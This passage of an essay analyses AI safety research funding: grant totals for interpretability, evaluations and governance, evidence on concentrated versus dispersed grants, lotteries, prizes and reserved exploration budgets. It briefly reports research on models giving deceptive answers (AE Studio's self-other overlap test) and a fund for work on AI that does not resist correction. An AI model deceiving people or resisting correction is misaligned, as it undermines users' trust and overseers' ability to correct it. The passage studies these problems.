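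Open Philanthropy gave more than twice that amount, $2.64 million, to a single interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. It also gave Harvard $1 million for work on interpretability and control. Northeastern University received two grants worth $1.2 million together (*Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research*, 2024; *Northeastern University*, 2023). Good Ventures (2024), Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists another $737,000 for a research group that also produces teaching materials. These five grants total $5.6 million.

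The US National Science Foundation then gave Northeastern $9 million for a platform that lets researchers study the internal activity of very large models, as NSF announced in 2024. Adding these sums changes the result a great deal:

| Money counted for interpretability | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The original list | $1.04 million | 37 |
| The five grants alone | $5.6 million | 7 |
| With the National Science Foundation grant | $14.6 million | 2.7 |
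| With Goodfire's first $50 million | $64.6 million | 0.8 |

To keep the comparison fair, the last row also adds the other venture capital to the field's total. None of these figures is reliable, because investment isn't the same as a grant and a full search would also find missing grants for other agendas. But the gap disappears after adding seven items, so we can't conclude from it that interpretability is short of money.

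Staff costs also suggest that the original list undercounts spending on interpretability. Arb Research counted at least 100 full-time researchers on reverse engineering alone. At $100,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, about ten times the list's interpretability total for all years. AI companies employ many of them. Others began on fellowships, which the list counts as training, a category that accounts for $326 million of its $764 million.

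A high number of papers per dollar wouldn't prove that a research agenda is neglected. Interpretability research is cheap, so it would probably produce more papers for the same money.

Grant totals for any agenda depend on what is counted. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending at about $12 million, counting technical alignment and oversight. Counting all the technical safety grants listed by that autumn gives $28 million, and Coefficient's broader definition gives $168 million. Manifund's Trace database covers 4,500 grants, but Manifund (2026) warns that AI did most of the topic labelling and may have made mistakes.

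### Did money lead or follow attention?

Funding for evaluations followed events. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for testing AI agents, citing surprisingly fast progress in language models. Grant lists show nothing for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million since, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. The zero must be wrong, because ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had been working since 2022 and had funding. The $97 million is too high, because $66 million of it is the budgets of public bodies in Canada, Australia and the EU that also do other work.

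The call for proposals still moved a lot of money. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had listed by autumn 2024. Its listed grants for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The real fall was smaller, because some 2024 grants were not yet on the website. But no other philanthropic funder was big enough to fill such a gap.

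It is harder to say whether this money drew researchers into evaluations. Evaluations were the largest topic at MATS by January 2026, which is consistent with that explanation. But the organisers had decided to move places to evaluations after the winter of 2023–24, before most of the grants. Funders and trainers may both have reacted to the same advances in AI.

In governance, funding grew before the surge in attention. Listed grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and had already nearly tripled between 2021 and 2022, to $10.3 million, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In 2019, Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, more than the listed governance grants for 2018 and 2020 to 2023 combined. The number of people in governance began to climb faster only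 around 2023, so a donor seems to have prepared for attention that arrived later.

A single donor can protect neglected work or contribute to its neglect. Open Philanthropy supported governance years before it was popular, then let much of technical safety shrink while concentrating on a topic in the news.

### What other sciences show about large grants and early winners

Kaare Aagaard's surname appears first on the main review of whether funders should concentrate their money, *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020).

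Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and read 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money out. Many of the empirical studies also found that returns stay flat or fall as grants get larger. But those studies mostly measure returns in papers and citations, which might not capture other things a large grant can buy, such as a shared tool or a long experiment.

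Early luck can also concentrate money. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt tested this in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), using a Dutch grant programme for young scientists. They compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one and had almost the same review scores. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants.

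That finding makes one AI safety success story harder to interpret. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), by Manifund, describes how four people used Manifund's money to give $143,000 to a new group called Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made so far. Manifund calculates that its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its programme had given out in total. The early donors may have spotted talent, but the first grant may also have made the later ones more likely, as in the Dutch programme. Nor does a large grant from another funder show that the research has made AI safer.

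Reviewers also tend to mark down unusual ideas. In an experiment at a medical school, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 reviewers, who didn't know who had written them. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The experiment didn't follow the projects to see whether the reviewers were wrong, but Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's finding that novel papers are slow to gain citations suggests that some were.

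Longer funding may encourage researchers to take risks. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones on shorter government grants for specific projects. The institute funds people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its biologists published about 39% more papers and nearly twice as many of the most cited ones, but also more flops. The institute picks its scientists carefully and pays them well, so its patience may not explain the whole difference.

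Patient funding seems especially important for theory, where a good researcher may have nothing to show after two years. A five-year grant would have let Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's story, keep working on her hard problem, though she might still have made no progress.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the few best, and draw lots among the rest. The main argument for it is that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, and found essentially no agreement between reviewers about the same application. But all 25 had eventually won funding, so the experiment didn't test whether reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 funded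 grants from the same agency and found that projects with better scores produced more papers, citations and patents, so a lottery among all applicants would discard useful information.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of exploratory grant since 2013. In a survey by Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020), 63% of the applicants who replied accepted the lottery for those grants, but only 40% wanted it for other types. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which weakens the claim that lotteries save time.

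At least one AI safety funding round would have suited a lottery. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes an effort to distribute $1 million in small grants, which the organisers started because they thought the field had too few people to assess such grants. They received 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 projects got money. Drawing lots among the endorsed projects would have given each about a 36% chance. It would also have allowed a fair comparison between similar projects with and without funding, which the field lacks.

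A lottery doesn't change who applies, so if most of the acceptable proposals are about a popular agenda, most of the winners will be too.

### Letting one reviewer decide

Another remedy is to let one enthusiastic reviewer fund a project that the others dislike. The Villum Foundation in Denmark does this by giving its reviewers a "golden ticket". There is little evidence yet on whether projects chosen this way turn out better than others.

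The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn began funding in 2019, has built a similar idea into its whole process. *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. Each recommender states how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant. According to the fund, an algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money, after which they discuss the results and revise their figures.

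Suppose four recommenders score one project 10, 1, 1 and 1, and all give another a 5. The second has the higher average, 5 against 3.25, and would win an ordinary vote. But if the recommenders take turns allocating money, the one who scored the first project 10 can fund it. The same fund also gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants that they can approve themselves.

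Having many independent decision-makers helps good projects, but it helps bad ones too. Imagine that any one funder has a 10% chance of backing a good but unfashionable project and a 5% chance of backing a bad one, and that there are nine bad projects for every good one:

| | One funder | Ten independent funders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good project gets money | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that a bad project gets money | 5% | 40% |
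| Share of funded projects that are good | 18% | 15% |

With ten funders, far more good projects get funded, and the quality of the average grant falls only slightly. This is a good trade if bad projects only waste money, but a worse one if some of them do harm, for instance by making AI more capable, because a harmful project then needs approval from only the least cautious funder. The benefit also depends on the funders judging independently, so ten funders who all ask the same expert for advice are no better than one.

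Independent grantmakers don't always choose unfashionable work, either. In July 2023, two Manifund grantmakers gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom. Both recipients later built widely used tools for studying SAEs. These small, early grants succeeded, and they also helped make SAEs the easiest topic for newcomers to work on.

### Prizes after the fact

A funder can also reward research that has already proved useful. This suits outsiders, who don't have to persuade anyone in advance. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on making AI systems that don't resist correction, which few agendas address. By September 2026 it had awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work and $132,000 in ordinary grants.

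Prizes work only if judges can recognise success, and in AI safety they may have to wait years to know what worked. Researchers need an income in the meantime, so prizes favour people who already have a job or savings.

Prizes can also draw crowds of researchers to a topic. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi, 2021) compared topics associated with a prize with similar topics that had none. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 37% more newcomers than the others. A prize could therefore bring people to a neglected safety agenda, but a prize for a popular agenda would make the crowding worse.

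### Reserving money for exploration

Funders can set aside part of their budget for work that would lose an open competition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done something like this since 2024. *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes its separate groups of recommenders, who look for projects that promote freedom or fairness. In 2026 the fund expected to give $2–4 million through the freedom track but recommended $31 million, more than twice as much as through the main track. The head of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. A reserved share guarantees only that somebody with different priorities will look at the applications, and it doesn't keep the money in the intended proportions unless the funder also sets a limit.

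Open Philanthropy sought a wider range of work in February 2025, with a call for technical safety proposals worth about $40 million. It listed 21 research areas, from jailbreaks to theory, including one for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Applicants could start with a 300-word summary, so suggesting an unusual idea took little effort. But applicants can also infer from a list of topics what the funder already believes in, and Open Philanthropy's previous call had brought in mostly work on evaluations.

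In *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI invited researchers from outside the field who might never have considered the subject. This is a sensible way to look for neglected ideas, which often revive through another discipline. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* found UK AISI's agenda surprisingly theoretical, with sections on information theory, game theory and cognitive science. By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million. Applications have since closed, and UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so researchers who changed subjects for one grant may have trouble finding another.

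AE Studio, a software company, avoids grant committees by spending some of its profits on what it calls neglected approaches. Its researchers argue that nobody knows which agenda will work, so somebody should test many unlikely ones. Their best-known idea, self-other overlap, draws on neuroscience and involves training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. In one simple test, this cut a mid-sized model's deceptive answers from 100% to 9%. The scenarios were artificial, so this is weak evidence about more capable models, but it is a result from an idea that few other groups were pursuing.

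A funder that reserves a share of its money for exploration has to define exploration, and applicants will describe their work to fit the definition, as cancer researchers may have done when oncogenes had their own budget. The funder could limit this by reserving the money for agendas with fewer than, say, 20 full-time researchers. Even 5% of Coefficient's expected $1 billion would be $50 million, more than the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which 15 evaluators advise several donors.

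### The case against spreading money thinly

Small grants take a lot of staff time. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams, so each would have to give away about $23 million a year for the teams to reach $1 billion. At grantmaking.ai's average of $30,000 a grant, that would take more than 750 grants per person. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

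Large funders can pass money to smaller ones instead. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, but made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has since taken over much of this role, with nearly 1,300 grants worth $9 million in total. Coefficient is one of BlueDot's main backers, so the field has kept its small grants but still depends on the same donor.

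Coefficient also thinks that powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so it prefers to give its strongest grantees more money now. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years. A short deadline favours concentrating on the best agendas, as in the worked examples based on Kitcher's model, but only if the funder is right about which agendas are best.

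Concentrated money can also rescue an unfashionable agenda that needs a critical mass. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was one of the researchers who first proposed debate, an alignment method that now gets little attention. A collection of $30,000 grants would not have built an organisation of Resolution's size around rigorous alignment research. But if Coefficient has chosen badly, it has made a $160 million mistake, and a typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

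Spreading money across many people can also leave each of them too little time. With $10 million, a funder could make about 330 grants of $30,000, or pay ten people $200,000 a year for five years. The small grants would test more ideas, but most would run out within months, and their recipients would need quick results to get another grant.

A lack of money may no longer be what limits the smallest agendas. Arb Research estimates that between 14 and 73 people work on the theory agendas it could count. Paying 73 people $200,000 each a year would cost less than $15 million, about 1.5% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Funders could easily afford that, but it wouldn't produce the mentors needed to train more theorists, and mentors take years to develop.
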